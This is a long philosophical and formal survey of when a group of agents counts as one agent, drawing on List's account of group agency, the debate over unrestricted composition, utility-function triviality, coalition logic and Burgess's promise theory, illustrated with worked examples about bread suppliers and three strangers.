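# When a group of agents counts as one agent

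## Agents, groups and the question of when many count as one

Group agency is the capacity of several agents to act as one. People often speak as if groups have this capacity, as when they say that a company raised its prices, a court rejected an appeal or a state went to war. One could also describe each of these events as the actions of individual clerks, judges and soldiers. Philosophers and formal theorists disagree about when the group description is literally true, and about how anyone could tell. Shussett (2024), in *Group Agency*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate, allows for groups as small as a pair and as large as a nation, and emphasizes how a group's structure works and how its members interact more than its size. Ant colonies and teams of computer programs can also be described as either one agent or many.

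### The basic terms

The philosopher Christian List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defines an agent as a system that meets three conditions. It has states that encode how things are (its beliefs), it has states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals), and it can act on its environment in pursuit of the goals and in line with the beliefs. For example, a cat that wants a mouse, believes the mouse is behind the fridge and waits there for it is an agent.

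On a generous interpretation, even a thermostat meets this standard, because it has a temperature reading, a target and a switch. But List (2015) remarks in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that little is gained by describing a thermostat as an agent, because a plain mechanical explanation is available.

The definition deliberately mentions neither people nor groups. List finds it ad hoc to define a group agent directly, by describing how people must act together to form one, because this would leave open what a company has in common with a person or a robot. It seems better to apply the same conditions to the company as to the cat.

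A collection is any set of agents, regardless of how they are related, such as the shoppers in a supermarket at this moment. A super-agent is a collection that itself counts as one agent, and the usual example is a company. Philosophers mostly call this a "group agent", especially when its members are people.

An agent inside a super-agent is a sub-agent. A company's sales department may be a sub-agent of the company and also a super-agent whose sub-agents are the salespeople. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit treats this nesting as a general pattern, found in corporations and their departments as well as in states and their citizens.

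A member is an agent that belongs to a group by role, acceptance or authorisation, not merely by being physically inside it. A company's members therefore include a bookkeeper who works from home but not a courier waiting in the lobby. A super-agent's boundary separates what is inside it from its environment. In a shop, the boundary is somewhere between the cashier and the customer.

### Three questions that look like one

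Someone who asks whether a group is one agent is usually asking three things at once:

- the boundary question: which things are inside?
- the binding question: what relation between them makes them a unit?
- the agency question: is the bound whole itself an agent?

An answer to one of these does not settle the others, as a few ordinary examples show.

A heap of sand has an inside, since anyone can say roughly which grains are in it, though not exactly where the heap stops and the beach begins. Gravity and friction bind it together. But the heap has no goals, so it is not an agent. The grains have no goals either, so the heap is not even a collection in the sense just given.

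A married couple has a much sharper boundary, since it consists of two people whose names are in a register. Much also binds them together, such as the joint bank accounts and shared responsibility for housework or raising children that Shussett mentions. It is far less clear whether the two together form a third agent. List distinguishes group agency from joint action, in which individuals coordinate under shared intentions, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs together. We can explain how the sofa got downstairs by each person's intentions, without attributing a belief or desire to the pair as such. Much of married life looks like this. A couple would be a harder case if they had a settled way of making decisions and kept to the result even when each of them privately leaned the other way.

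With a company, the harder question is where it ends. Employment contracts and a chain of command bind it together, but it is unclear whether it includes cleaners employed by an outside firm, shareholders, franchise holders or leased lorries. One can be fairly sure that a company is an agent, more so than with almost any other group. Economists routinely model a firm as an agent that maximises expected profit, given its beliefs about the market, and List thinks that corporations often fit this model better than most individual human beings do.

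The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held in 1975 that talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes is plainly metaphorical. For Quinton, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is only to say that all or most industrial workers are. List is willing to grant this for the working class, which may be too amorphous to be an agent, but not for a firm or a court. A distinction Virginia Held drew in a 1970 article on moral responsibility helps explain the difference. A random collection is nothing more than its individual members, but a description of an organised group must also include the method by which its members decide as a group. Quinton's translation into facts about "most workers" leaves out any such method, and defenders of group agents must show that a decision method can make a whole with beliefs and goals of its own.

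### Five cases

A handful of cases will serve to test the proposed answers.

A swimmer is in trouble off a beach. Strangers on the sand each do something useful: one runs for a rope, another wades in, somebody telephones for an ambulance. They get the swimmer out and go home without learning one another's names. (The case is a variant of one that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses.)

Three judges must decide as a court whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the verdict depends on several narrower questions. Each judge has an opinion on each question, but the court must issue a single ruling.

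A company with a board and departments can still owe its old debts and pursue its business after everyone from its founding year has left. Shussett reports that several philosophers think this ability to survive changes in membership distinguishes an organised group from a mere collection, which becomes a different collection when someone leaves.

In an ant colony, thousands of ants forage, dig and tend the brood, each responding to what it meets nearby. No ant gives the others orders, yet together they feed and house the colony.

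The last case is a dentist in Lima, a goalkeeper in Oslo and a piano tuner in Nagoya who have never met. Nothing connects them except that someone listed them together, which makes them an arbitrary aggregate. Even the supermarket's shoppers are more connected, since they are at least in the same building.

### Why the answer matters

One reason is prediction. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory account of what separates a real super-agent from agents that merely happen to be together, and instead uses the practical test of whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. The test draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. Kulveit and the AI model Claude work through some cases in the dialogue *Hierarchical Agency*. An ant colony may be easier to predict as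 something that tries to survive, grow and protect its queen than from the encounters of single ants. A random crowd is probably easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds. Someone who models a crowd as an agent will look for a plan that nobody has, while someone who models a company as a crowd will be surprised when a new manager continues the old policy.

List argues that if social scientists cannot explain what certain groups do without treating them as agents, we have at least a provisional reason to believe that they really are agents, just as physicists believe in the forces that their explanations require. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on whether treating the groups as agents is indispensable. A one-agent model may be shorter and easier to use than a model of every employee without being indispensable, so a sceptic can accept that the model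 is convenient without accepting that the group is really an agent.

Bargaining is another reason the question matters, because an agreement needs another party who can keep it. A supplier who signs a contract with a company expects to be paid even if the manager who signed it resigns the following week. Nobody can make that kind of deal with the shoppers in a supermarket, because persuading one of them does not commit the others. Groups that can make deals often do so through a person they have authorised to act for them, a "proxy agent", as Shussett puts it, using the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's term. A negotiator therefore needs to know whether the person across the table has that authority and whether the rest of the group will honour any concessions that person makes.

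The question also matters for blame. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, Townsend Thoresen. Yet, as List recounts, the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Unless the company was itself an agent, and not just many people at work, there may have been no one else to blame.

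List cautions that wanting someone to blame does not show that the group is a fit target for blame. If pedestrians in a town centre get caught in a freak stampede, and neither they nor the police nor the local government did anything wrong, then no one is responsible, including the crowd as a group.

### What agency does not settle

The claim that a company is an agent is much more limited than it can sound, and it leaves at least three other questions open.

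An agent in this sense need not feel anything. List distinguishes awareness, which is holding and using information, from experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. The FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation, but List tentatively argues that it has no experience, because organised groups seem to lack the dense internal feedback of a human cortex. The argument depends on integrated information theory, a controversial theory that ties consciousness to how a system integrates information.

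The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had argued the opposite, that if materialism is true and its standards for consciousness are liberal enough to include small mammals and intelligent aliens, then the United States is probably conscious too. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List's rejection is too quick, because groups could in principle have the required integration, but it doesn't fully side with either view. Ordinary opinion is closer to List's view. In a 2007 study that List cites, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people were much more willing to attribute intentions to groups than conscious feelings, though later work suggests that this intuition varies somewhat between cultures. All sides can agree that a state or a company has goals.

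Legal personality is also distinct from agency. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. Two people hold an office that exercises those rights in the river's name. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of them, and a minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. The river need not form beliefs or make plans, because the office-holders do that. An ant colony, by contrast, is a plausible candidate for agency but has no standing in court.

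Responsibility requires more than agency. On List's account, an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has reasonable access to the information it needs to make them, and has control over its choices. The cat by the fridge does not meet the first condition. A company might meet all three if it has procedures for judging its own conduct and acting on the result, but that depends on how people have set it up. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations to have such procedures before they receive a licence.

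### The criteria

There are several tests for when a group of agents counts as one agent. Promise theory models cooperation through what each agent declares about its own behaviour and how such declarations can bind agents together. A membership criterion picks out those who belong by role, acceptance or authorisation. Philosophers of joint action look for shared intentions, or for a joint commitment that no party can cancel alone. Others look for judgements that the group forms as a group, which may differ from those of its members. Decision theorists ask whether a single set of preferences could explain all the group's choices. Dependence criteria set the boundary by measuring how the parts vary with one another and with things outside the group. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating it as one agent predicts its behaviour, a standard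 that becomes stricter when the predictions must also hold after someone intervenes on the group.

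## Why any collection can be called an agent

Almost nobody would call a dentist in Lima, a goalkeeper in Oslo and a piano tuner in Nagoya a single agent, but it is hard to say why they aren't one. There is an argument from metaphysics that the three make up a single whole, and another from decision theory that whatever they do, they act as if pursuing a goal. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to accept that the three form a whole with a goal, and the same reasoning applies to any other group of agents.

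### Any agents make up a whole

The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen (1987) asks in *When Are Objects Parts?* what one would have to do to some objects to make them compose something. He calls this the Special Composition Question. Objects compose a thing if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the thing overlaps at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house, and so do its north and south halves.

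One natural answer is that objects compose something when they touch. Van Inwagen is convinced, however, that no new object comes into existence when two people shake hands. A stricter answer requires the objects to be fastened together, like a nut threaded on a bolt, so that most pushes and pulls would not separate them. Neither answer suits groups. A company's staff are seldom all in contact and never fastened together, while a rugby scrum easily passes the contact test. In his later book *Material Beings*, van Inwagen answers that several objects compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, which implies that cats exist but houses, strictly speaking, do not.

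The philosopher David Lewis gave a much more generous answer: always. Any objects that do not overlap compose something, even someone's nose and the Eiffel Tower. Philosophers call this view unrestricted composition, or universalism. Lewis's argument for it, which Theodore Sider later developed, appeals to vagueness. In the version that Korman sets out in *The Argument from Vagueness*, it has four premises:

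1. If universalism is false, there can be a series of cases that runs from objects that definitely compose nothing to objects that definitely compose something, with hardly any difference between neighbouring cases.
2. Every such series contains either borderline cases of composition or a sharp cut-off.
3. There cannot be borderline cases of composition.
4. There cannot be a sharp cut-off.

It follows that universalism is true.

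Korman's example is the assembly of a hammer. Suppose the world contains only a handle and a head, and they are partly attached. If it is vague whether they compose anything, it is also vague whether the world contains two things or three. But the sentence "there are exactly two concrete things" needs little beyond "there is", "not" and "is the same as", and none of these seems vague in the way that "bald" is. This supports premise 3. The argument for premise 4 is that a sharp cut-off would be arbitrary, since a difference of a fraction of a nanometre in the distance between two atoms could hardly explain why a hammer exists in one case and not in the next.

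Anyone who wants to deny that the three strangers compose anything has to choose one of several responses, each of which has drawbacks. They can deny that anything ever composes anything, so that the series never reaches a case of composition. They can say that existence itself is vague, as Korman does in a closing note. They can accept a cut-off that nothing explains, or tie the cut-off to something that might begin abruptly, such as consciousness.

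Suppose the dentist, the goalkeeper and the tuner meet online, start lending one another money and after ten years sign a partnership deed. Lewis's reasoning implies that if they compose something on the day they sign, they already composed something before they met.

That does not make the earlier whole an agent. *From unrestricted composition to unrestricted caninity* (Pruss 2015) illustrates Sider's argument with the particles in every second book on a shelf, which drift by tiny steps until they form a dog. Even if the particles composed something all along, they did not compose a dog while they were still in the books. The defence of premise 3 also doesn't apply to dogs or agents, because vagueness about whether a thing is an agent doesn't change how many things there are. A thermostat, for example, is a borderline agent, but we can still count thermostats. The argument from vagueness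 therefore implies that three people compose a whole, but not that the whole has goals.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

Decision theorists often describe what an agent wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to each thing that could happen, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. A rational agent acts so as to make the number, or its average over uncertain results, as high as possible. The argument about goals needs only two premises:

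1. A system is an agent if its behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Any behaviour of any system maximises some utility function.

It follows that every system is an agent, including the whole made of the three strangers.

Premise 2 is easy to prove. Suppose that at some moment the dentist can drill or rest, the goalkeeper can dive left or right, and the tuner can tighten or loosen a string. There are eight combinations. The dentist drills, the goalkeeper dives left, and the tuner tightens. We can define a utility function that equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the others. Together, the three have maximized this function. If the goalkeeper had dived right, we could have defined a different function that fit just as well.

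The trick also works for a whole lifetime of behaviour in an uncertain world. The three strangers' behaviour can be described by a rule that gives their joint action in every situation they could meet. If the utility is 1 when they follow that rule throughout and 0 when they ever depart from it, then following it guarantees them 1 whatever their surroundings do, and no other plan could get more. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

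A constant function is simpler still. If all eight combinations are worth 5, the strangers' actual behaviour is optimal, but so is anything else they might have done. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* points out that a model with a constant utility makes no false predictions, but no substantive ones either. The function with values 0 and 1 singles out one combination in eight, but we could write it down in advance only if we already knew what each of the three strangers was going to do.

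The same problem arises in machine learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, tries to recover the reward from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. To address this, they preferred rewards that separate the observed behaviour as clearly as possible from worse alternatives. This rules out the constant function, but if rewards may depend on the actions themselves, it doesn't rule out the function with values 0 and 1, which separates the observed behaviour from everything else.

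One might instead allow only utility functions that depend on outcomes and not on the behaviour that led to them. This rules out some patterns of choice. A trader who likes money might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the original apple. No function of fruit and money alone can fit these choices, since the trader ends up with the same apple and three pennies fewer. A function of the trader's whole history can fit them, so the effect of the restriction depends on what counts as an outcome. On a single occasion, it rules out very little. The strangers' outcomes might be a filled tooth, a saved penalty and a string at the right pitch, and a function worth 1 for exactly those outcomes fits as easily as before.

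Premise 1 is the weak one. List's definition requires an agent to act on its goals, but the utility function in the example didn't guide anyone's actions, because an observer made it up afterwards.

### Powers for every subset

Logicians who study groups are often just as permissive. In the early 2000s Marc Pauly introduced coalition logic, which describes what groups of players can achieve in a game. For every subset *C* of the players and every statement φ, it has a formula [*C*]φ, which is true if the players in *C* have a joint choice that guarantees φ whatever the others do. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (2026) describes this logic as being about what agents can force, and contrasts it with a "socially friendly" extension by Valentin Goranko and Sebastian Enqvist that also covers what agents can enable others to do.

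The definition does not require the players in *C* to know one another. If the dentist can guarantee that a tooth is filled, and the tuner can guarantee that a piano is in tune, then the coalition of the two can guarantee both, which neither can do alone. But this power is only the combination of their individual powers. The formula describes what a coalition could force if its members made the right choices, but it does not specify whether they have any way of making those choices together.

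Logics of "seeing to it that" describe what agents bring about, and they allow any set of agents to be named as a group. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, criticises these logics for tending towards one of two extremes. In most of them, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that contains it. If a dentist fills a tooth, for example, the group consisting of the dentist and a goalkeeper fills it too. In logics of strict joint agency, a group never brings about what a smaller group within it brings about. Neither rule fits ordinary judgements of responsibility, since a whole gang or only some of its members may be to blame for a robbery, depending on who did what.

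Troquard still lets any non-empty set of agents count as a group in name. But a group of two or more brings something about only if relations of assistance connect its members. In Troquard's notation, *E*ᵢφ means that agent *i* brings about φ, and *A*ⱼφ means that agent *j* tries to. Then *i* successfully assists *j* towards φ when

*E*ᵢ(*A*ⱼφ → φ) and *A*ⱼφ.

*i* assists *j* towards φ when *i* brings it about that φ happens if *j* tries, and *j* does try. Troquard draws assistance as arrows between subgroups and calls the result a cohesion network. No arrow may start or end at the whole group, since the aim is to explain what the group does through what its parts do. Every member must belong to a subgroup at one end of some arrow. The group brings about φ if, in at least one permitted network, every arrow corresponds to actual assistance towards φ.

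For three people lifting a piano, Troquard uses the network in which each person assists the other two. They lift it together if each tries and also brings it about that the piano goes up if the other two try. By contrast, in the comic strip *Peanuts*, Lucy offers to hold a football for Charlie Brown to kick and then pulls it away. Charlie Brown tries, but Lucy does not bring it about that he succeeds if he tries, so the pair does not bring about the kick. In a 1952 strip, she fails without malice, by holding the ball too tightly.

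The three strangers also fail this test. For the three to fill the tooth together, the goalkeeper and the tuner would each have to give or receive help towards filling it, and they do neither. The three also don't jointly bring about the combined result of a filled tooth, a saved penalty and a tuned piano. An agent can receive help towards a result only if it is trying to achieve that result, and none of the three is trying to achieve the combined one.

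Troquard's condition is still much weaker than agency. On the most permissive version, holding a door for a courier is enough to briefly form a group that gets the courier inside. The strangers who rescue the swimmer may also meet the condition. Following the philosopher Seumas Miller, Troquard does not require the group to be aware of a collective goal. He also does not address whether the group will last, and he leaves the designer of the system to choose which networks to permit.

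### Four replies, tried on the strangers

The simplest reply is to accept that the dentist, the goalkeeper and the tuner are an agent, though a very dull one. Lewis held a similar view about strange wholes. He thought that people usually ignore them, much as someone who complains that there is nothing to eat ignores the food in the shops. This reply avoids any arbitrary cut-off. But a hundred shoppers form more than 10^30 different collections, and on this view every one of them is an agent. A supplier who wanted to distinguish the agents that can pay bills from all the others would need a new word for them.

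A more demanding reply is that a collection is an agent only if treating it as one improves predictions. This rules out the constant function and the function written down after the event, but the sum of the members' own utility functions is a better candidate. Suppose the dentist, the goalkeeper and the tuner each have sensible goals, described by a utility function, and pursue them well. Since nothing any of them does affects the others, the sum of the three functions is highest exactly when each of them does what is best by their own function. The strangers therefore maximise the sum, and someone who knew it could predict their behaviour quite well.

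The sum offers no gain over three separate models of three people. If the standard is a gain, the strangers don't count as one agent, which is the right result. But a gain depends on who is predicting and what they already know. An observer with a perfect model of every employee might gain nothing from treating a company as one agent, while an observer who knew only its published accounts would gain a lot. Dennett tries to make such gains less subjective with his notion of a real pattern, one that allows a shorter description than a full list of the data.

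Others would require a group to adapt when circumstances change, but the three strangers meet that requirement. The idea behind it is that an agent that wants something changes its behaviour when the old behaviour would no longer get it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* accordingly calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model. If a patient cancels, the dentist goes to lunch, and if the striker prepares to shoot right, the goalkeeper leans that way. Maximising the sum of the strangers' utilities explains both changes, so requiring adaptation alone does not rule them out as an agent.

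One could keep them out by requiring that the parts adapt to one another in ways that serve the goal of the whole. When a company's driver falls ill, the dispatcher rearranges the deliveries, whereas nobody in Oslo or Nagoya does anything differently when the dentist falls ill. But this requirement is already a condition on how the parts are related, so it leads to the last reply, that a collection is an agent only if some relation binds its members from within.

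This seems to be the most natural thing to say about the strangers, but it needs some care because any two things are related somehow. The dentist and the goalkeeper attract each other by gravity, and all three strangers are on the same list. The binding relation has to affect what the members do, and even that may not be enough. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, reports a classification in which the two main sources of "collectiveness" are causes, internal or external, and shared purposes or goals. If all three strangers stop work to watch the same televised cup final, an external cause connects their behaviour, but they are no closer to being one agent.

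The relation that binds agents together also need not set a boundary around them. In Mark Burgess's promise theory, an observer can draw a boundary around any set of agents, so a company differs from a collection such as a dentist, a goalkeeper and a piano tuner in the promises between its members.

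## Three ways to bind agents in promise theory

The idea of describing groups by their promises came from managing computers. In the 1990s the computer scientist Mark Burgess developed CFEngine, a program that runs on each machine in a data centre and keeps it in an agreed state. Researchers at the time mostly modelled such systems through obligations and remote commands, as if a central controller could make every machine obey. Burgess recalls in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) that these models did not scale beyond simple controllers. In 2004 he proposed promise theory as an alternative, which assumes that each agent controls only itself. The textbook *Promise Theory* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) applies it to subjects including buying milk, military systems and computer networks.

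### Offers and acceptances

In promise theory, an agent is any bounded process whose behaviour no outside influence can fully determine. People, cells, atoms and programs all qualify. A promise is an agent's declared intention about its own behaviour, not a guarantee or an obligation. An agent needs neither a mind nor words to make one, so in this technical sense even a door handle promises to open a door. The basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about itself.

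One agent therefore cannot influence another by its own promises alone. Suppose a baker offers loaves to a shopkeeper:

baker → shopkeeper: +loaves

The plus sign marks an offer, which constrains only the baker. The loaves get onto the shelves only if the shopkeeper promises to take them:

shopkeeper → baker: −loaves

The minus sign marks a promise to accept. If the offer and the acceptance differ, only their overlap takes effect. If a baker offers deliveries from Monday to Thursday and a shopkeeper accepts them from Wednesday to Saturday, they will do business on Wednesday and Thursday. Burgess calls an attempt to proceed without acceptance an imposition, and compares it to throwing someone a ball without arranging it first. The receiver always makes the final decision, a rule he calls the Downstream Principle.

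Promises can also carry conditions. The baker may promise loaves if flour arrives, but this promise is incomplete because the shopkeeper doesn't know whether flour is coming. The baker completes the promise by also promising the shopkeeper to accept flour from a miller who offers it.

### Inside, outside and surface

Burgess (2018), in *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, builds groups out of these elements. A bare super-agent consists of some separate agents and the promises they make to one another, which he calls interior promises:

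bare super-agent = ⟨agents, interior promises⟩

A dressed super-agent also includes the exterior promises, which agents inside the boundary make to agents outside it:

dressed super-agent = ⟨agents, interior promises, exterior promises⟩

Interior promises are meant to hold the group together, while exterior promises are its inputs and outputs. The surface is the set of agents in the group that are connected to the outside.

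Suppose a miller, a baker, a driver and a shopkeeper supply a town with bread. The miller's promise of flour to the baker is interior. The shopkeeper's promise to sell bread to customers and the miller's promise to take grain from a farmer are exterior. The surface therefore consists of the miller and the shopkeeper, and customers do not need to know that the baker and the driver exist.

Burgess uses "super-agent" for any such unit, including a molecule or a radio. The term does not imply that the unit has goals and acts on them, which List's definition of an agent requires.

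### Three bindings on the same four agents

Burgess distinguishes three patterns of promises that can bind agents together. They are easiest to compare as matrices. Each row shows what one agent promises to the agents in the columns, with + for an offer, − for an acceptance, ± for both and 0 for no promise.

In a membership binding, a host grants membership and the others accept it. Suppose the miller keeps the register of a bread cooperative:

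| | Miller | Baker | Driver | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 0 | + | + | + |
| Baker | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shopkeeper | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the driver leaves, we delete the driver's row and column, and the miller still connects the other two agents. If the miller leaves, all the remaining entries are zero.

The host may also be outside the boundary. If the town council keeps the register, every membership promise is between the council and one of the four, so the matrix of interior promises is all zeros. Any of the four can then leave without affecting the others' membership, but they all lose it at once if the council closes the register. Burgess describes leadership as a way of giving agents a common standard. A trail, a compass direction or a rule can do that too, so the centre that agents rally around need not be a person or an office.

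In a mutual binding, every agent offers membership to every other and accepts it in return:

| | Miller | Baker | Driver | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 0 | ± | ± | ± |
| Baker | ± | 0 | ± | ± |
| Driver | ± | ± | 0 | ± |
| Shopkeeper | ± | ± | ± | 0 |

When each agent promises every other to play its part, any one of the four can leave and the remaining three are as tightly bound as before. The drawback is that the number of promises grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents fill twelve cells of the matrix, a fifth would add eight more, and forty would fill 1,560. Burgess thinks that agents with very little trust in one another do need a network like this.

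In a dependency binding, each agent relies on what another provides. For the four bread suppliers, this gives a chain:

| | Miller | Baker | Driver | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Baker | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Shopkeeper | 0 | 0 | − | 0 |

If the driver leaves, the chain splits, with the miller and baker still connected and the shopkeeper alone. If the miller leaves, the other three are still connected, so the matrix shows no problem, but the baker has no flour and the bread runs out. The baker can repair this by finding another miller. By the Downstream Principle, it was the baker's job to have one in reserve.

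A chain also has drawbacks that the matrix does not show. If milling takes two hours, baking four, and driving and shelving one each, then by a formula in Burgess's *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), the whole process takes between four hours, the time of the slowest step, and eight, the sum. A customer at the end of the chain has a promise only from the shopkeeper that the rest of it works. For full assurance, every intermediary would have to make promises to the customer as well as to its neighbours. Burgess calculates that the number of promises then grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, so people usually rely on trust instead.

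### Parts that cannot leave

Burgess also describes an especially strong kind of group, made up of strongly cooperative agents that nobody can separate without breaking a promise to the outside. An example is an organism whose parts are all different and all necessary. The four suppliers form such a group if they promise the town fresh bread by seven every morning and there is only one of each. If there were a second driver, either driver could leave without breaking the promise.

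Whether a group can spare a part depends on the promise. The bread suppliers need their baker to provide bread by seven, but not to keep the shop open until six.

Taken literally, the condition about outside promises is too easy to meet. If we treat the dentist, the goalkeeper and the piano tuner as a unit, we can say that it promises to fill teeth, save penalties and tune pianos. If the dentist leaves, the unit can no longer keep its promise to fill teeth, so the dentist seems as indispensable as an organism's heart. The condition works only for promises that belong to the group as a whole and not just to one of its parts. To identify these, we need a rule for deriving the promises of the whole from those of the parts.

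### From seven agents to two

Burgess's rule is coarse-graining, a term from physics for replacing a detailed description with a rougher one. One replaces several agents with a single agent, drops the promises between them and combines the promises they make to outsiders. Burgess illustrates this with seven agents, whose promises have the contents *b*₁ to *b*₆:

| From | To | Promise |
|---|---|---|
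| *A*₁ | *A*₅ | +*b*₁ |
| *A*₂ | *A*₅ | +*b*₁ |
| *A*₄ | *A*₅ | +*b*₂ |
| *A*₄ | *A*₆ | −*b*₃ |
| *A*₃ | *A*₂ | +*b*₄ |
| *A*₂ | *A*₄ | +*b*₅ |
| *A*₆ | *A*₇ | +*b*₆ |

He groups *A*₁ to *A*₄ into a super-agent *S*, and *A*₅ to *A*₇ into a super-agent *R*. The promises *b*₄ and *b*₅ are interior to *S*, and *b*₆ is interior to *R*.

Suppose an observer first merges only *S*. The three offers to *A*₅ become one:

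*S* → *A*₅: +(*b*₁ ∪ *b*₂)

The union sign ∪ means that *S* offers everything in *b*₁ and *b*₂ together. *S* also accepts *b*₃ from *A*₆. Agent *A*₃, which dealt only with *A*₂, has disappeared from view. If the observer then merges *R* as well, a single line is left:

*S* → *R*: +(*b*₁ ∪ *b*₂), −*b*₃

This is simple, but it leaves out some things *R* might want to know. Two agents promised *b*₁, so *S* would still offer it if *A*₁ left. Only *A*₄ promised *b*₂ and promised to accept *b*₃, so *S* would lose both if *A*₄ left. Burgess calls the lost information a directory, a list of which part makes which promise. A super-agent is transparent to outsiders if it gives them its directory. Otherwise, it needs something like a reception desk. A bank may promise to hand out cash, but a particular teller has to do it, and customers need a way to reach that teller.

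The example also shows how little a super-agent requires. *A*₁ exchanges no promises with the other members of *S*, and it belongs to *S* only because Burgess put it there. The example lists offers without acceptances, and one acceptance without an offer. Under the theory's rule, no influence would pass between any of the seven agents until they added the missing offers and acceptances.

### Promises that no part makes

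Sometimes a whole makes a promise that cannot be obtained by coarse-graining the promises of its parts. Burgess's smallest example is a water molecule. Two atoms promise to be hydrogen and one promises to be oxygen. Each hydrogen atom offers an electron, and the oxygen atom accepts two. The three together promise to be water, which none of them promises alone.

Burgess calls a promise irreducible if its content is not included in the combined promises that the parts make to the same recipient. The three strangers make no irreducible promise, because everything they promise as a unit is already a promise of the dentist, the goalkeeper or the tuner. The bread suppliers do make one, because neither the baker nor anyone else can promise the town bread by seven without relying on the others. O'Reilly's *Systemic Promises* gives the example of a fire service that promises to cover half a city and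 respond to several emergencies at once, which none of its components could do alone.

It is less clear who makes such a promise, because agents can speak only for themselves. Burgess distinguishes declaring a promise from keeping it. The leader of a troop can declare that the troop will surround a house, but it takes all the soldiers to do it. The declaration is consistent with the rule that agents speak only for themselves if we read it as a conditional promise, in which the leader promises that the house will be surrounded provided the soldiers keep their own promises.

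Whether a promise is irreducible may depend on how one describes it. Suppose four soldiers each promise to guard a different side of a house. None of them promises to surround the house, but guards on the north, south, east and west sides amount to the same thing. Burgess accepts that an irreducible promise builds on the promises of the parts, but not that it is a simple sum of promises of the same type, and someone has to decide what counts as the same type.

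Burgess also seems to hold two views on whether the promise of a whole survives when an observer can see its parts. He writes of water that the promise of H₂O is no longer a promise once an outsider can make out the separate atoms. Later in the same work, he holds that the promises of the parts are prerequisites for the promise of the whole and do not replace it. The later view is more plausible, since a customer who learns the baker's name can still count on bread by seven.

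### Does the boundary need promises inside it?

Burgess's definition of a bare super-agent requires promises that at least partially link the agents inside it. Yet Burgess also writes that an observer could draw a line around any collection of agents and call it a super-agent, with or without promises from the agents. By this looser standard, the three strangers would count as a super-agent if someone called them one, even though they don't meet the definition.

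The two can be reconciled if there are two ways of being a unit. Burgess does something like this when he defines a subspace, a connected region of agents. Either an outside observer picks out the agents, or the agents label and coordinate themselves. An observer can then choose which agents to discuss, but whether anything holds them together depends on their interior promises. Burgess leans towards the stricter sense in 2026, when he describes a superagent as forming when agents voluntarily give up part of their autonomy to cooperate on a larger scale. According to O'Reilly's chapter, residents who merely share a building are not really a system, though they could become one by promising to work together.

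The stricter definition still has gaps. If partial links are enough, the strangers need only one. If the tuner promises to send the goalkeeper a postcard every year and the goalkeeper promises to read it, the trio is partially linked, although the dentist has nothing to do with either of them. The definition also appears to exclude a group whose host is outside the boundary, which Burgess lists as one of his three bindings, because such a group may have no interior promises.

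An obvious repair is to require that a path of matched offers and acceptances connect every member to every other, and to count an outside host as part of the group for this purpose. This excludes the dentist, and it excludes *A*₁ from *S*. But it doesn't determine where the group ends. The shopkeeper promises bread to customers, who promise to pay for it, and the farmer has a similar arrangement with the miller. These promises have the same form as the ones between the miller and the baker, and are exterior only because we drew the group's boundary before considering them.

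Burgess's treatment of tenancy raises the same difficulty. In his sense, a tenant uses something a host provides, in return for meeting a condition, and keeps a separate identity. His examples include club members and employees. But he also uses the labels "host" and "tenant" for the membership binding, which is supposed to make a super-agent. The same exchange of promises can therefore be read as making an employee part of the company or a kind of guest. Elsewhere he holds that a rider and a horse do not form an enclosed super-agent, while a driver and a car seem to, because the car encloses the driver. That distinction rests on physical containment rather than promises, and it gives odd results, since a rider and a horse may coordinate far more closely than a taxi and its sleeping passenger. Philosophical accounts of membership and statistical measures of dependence are both attempts at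 a better criterion.

### A unit or an agent?

Even if we have settled on a boundary and found matched promises throughout the group, it is still an open question whether the group is an agent. Burgess calls a super-agent an abstraction with a fictitious boundary, and holds that it has no agency independent of its members. If someone sends it a message, one of its members has to receive it.

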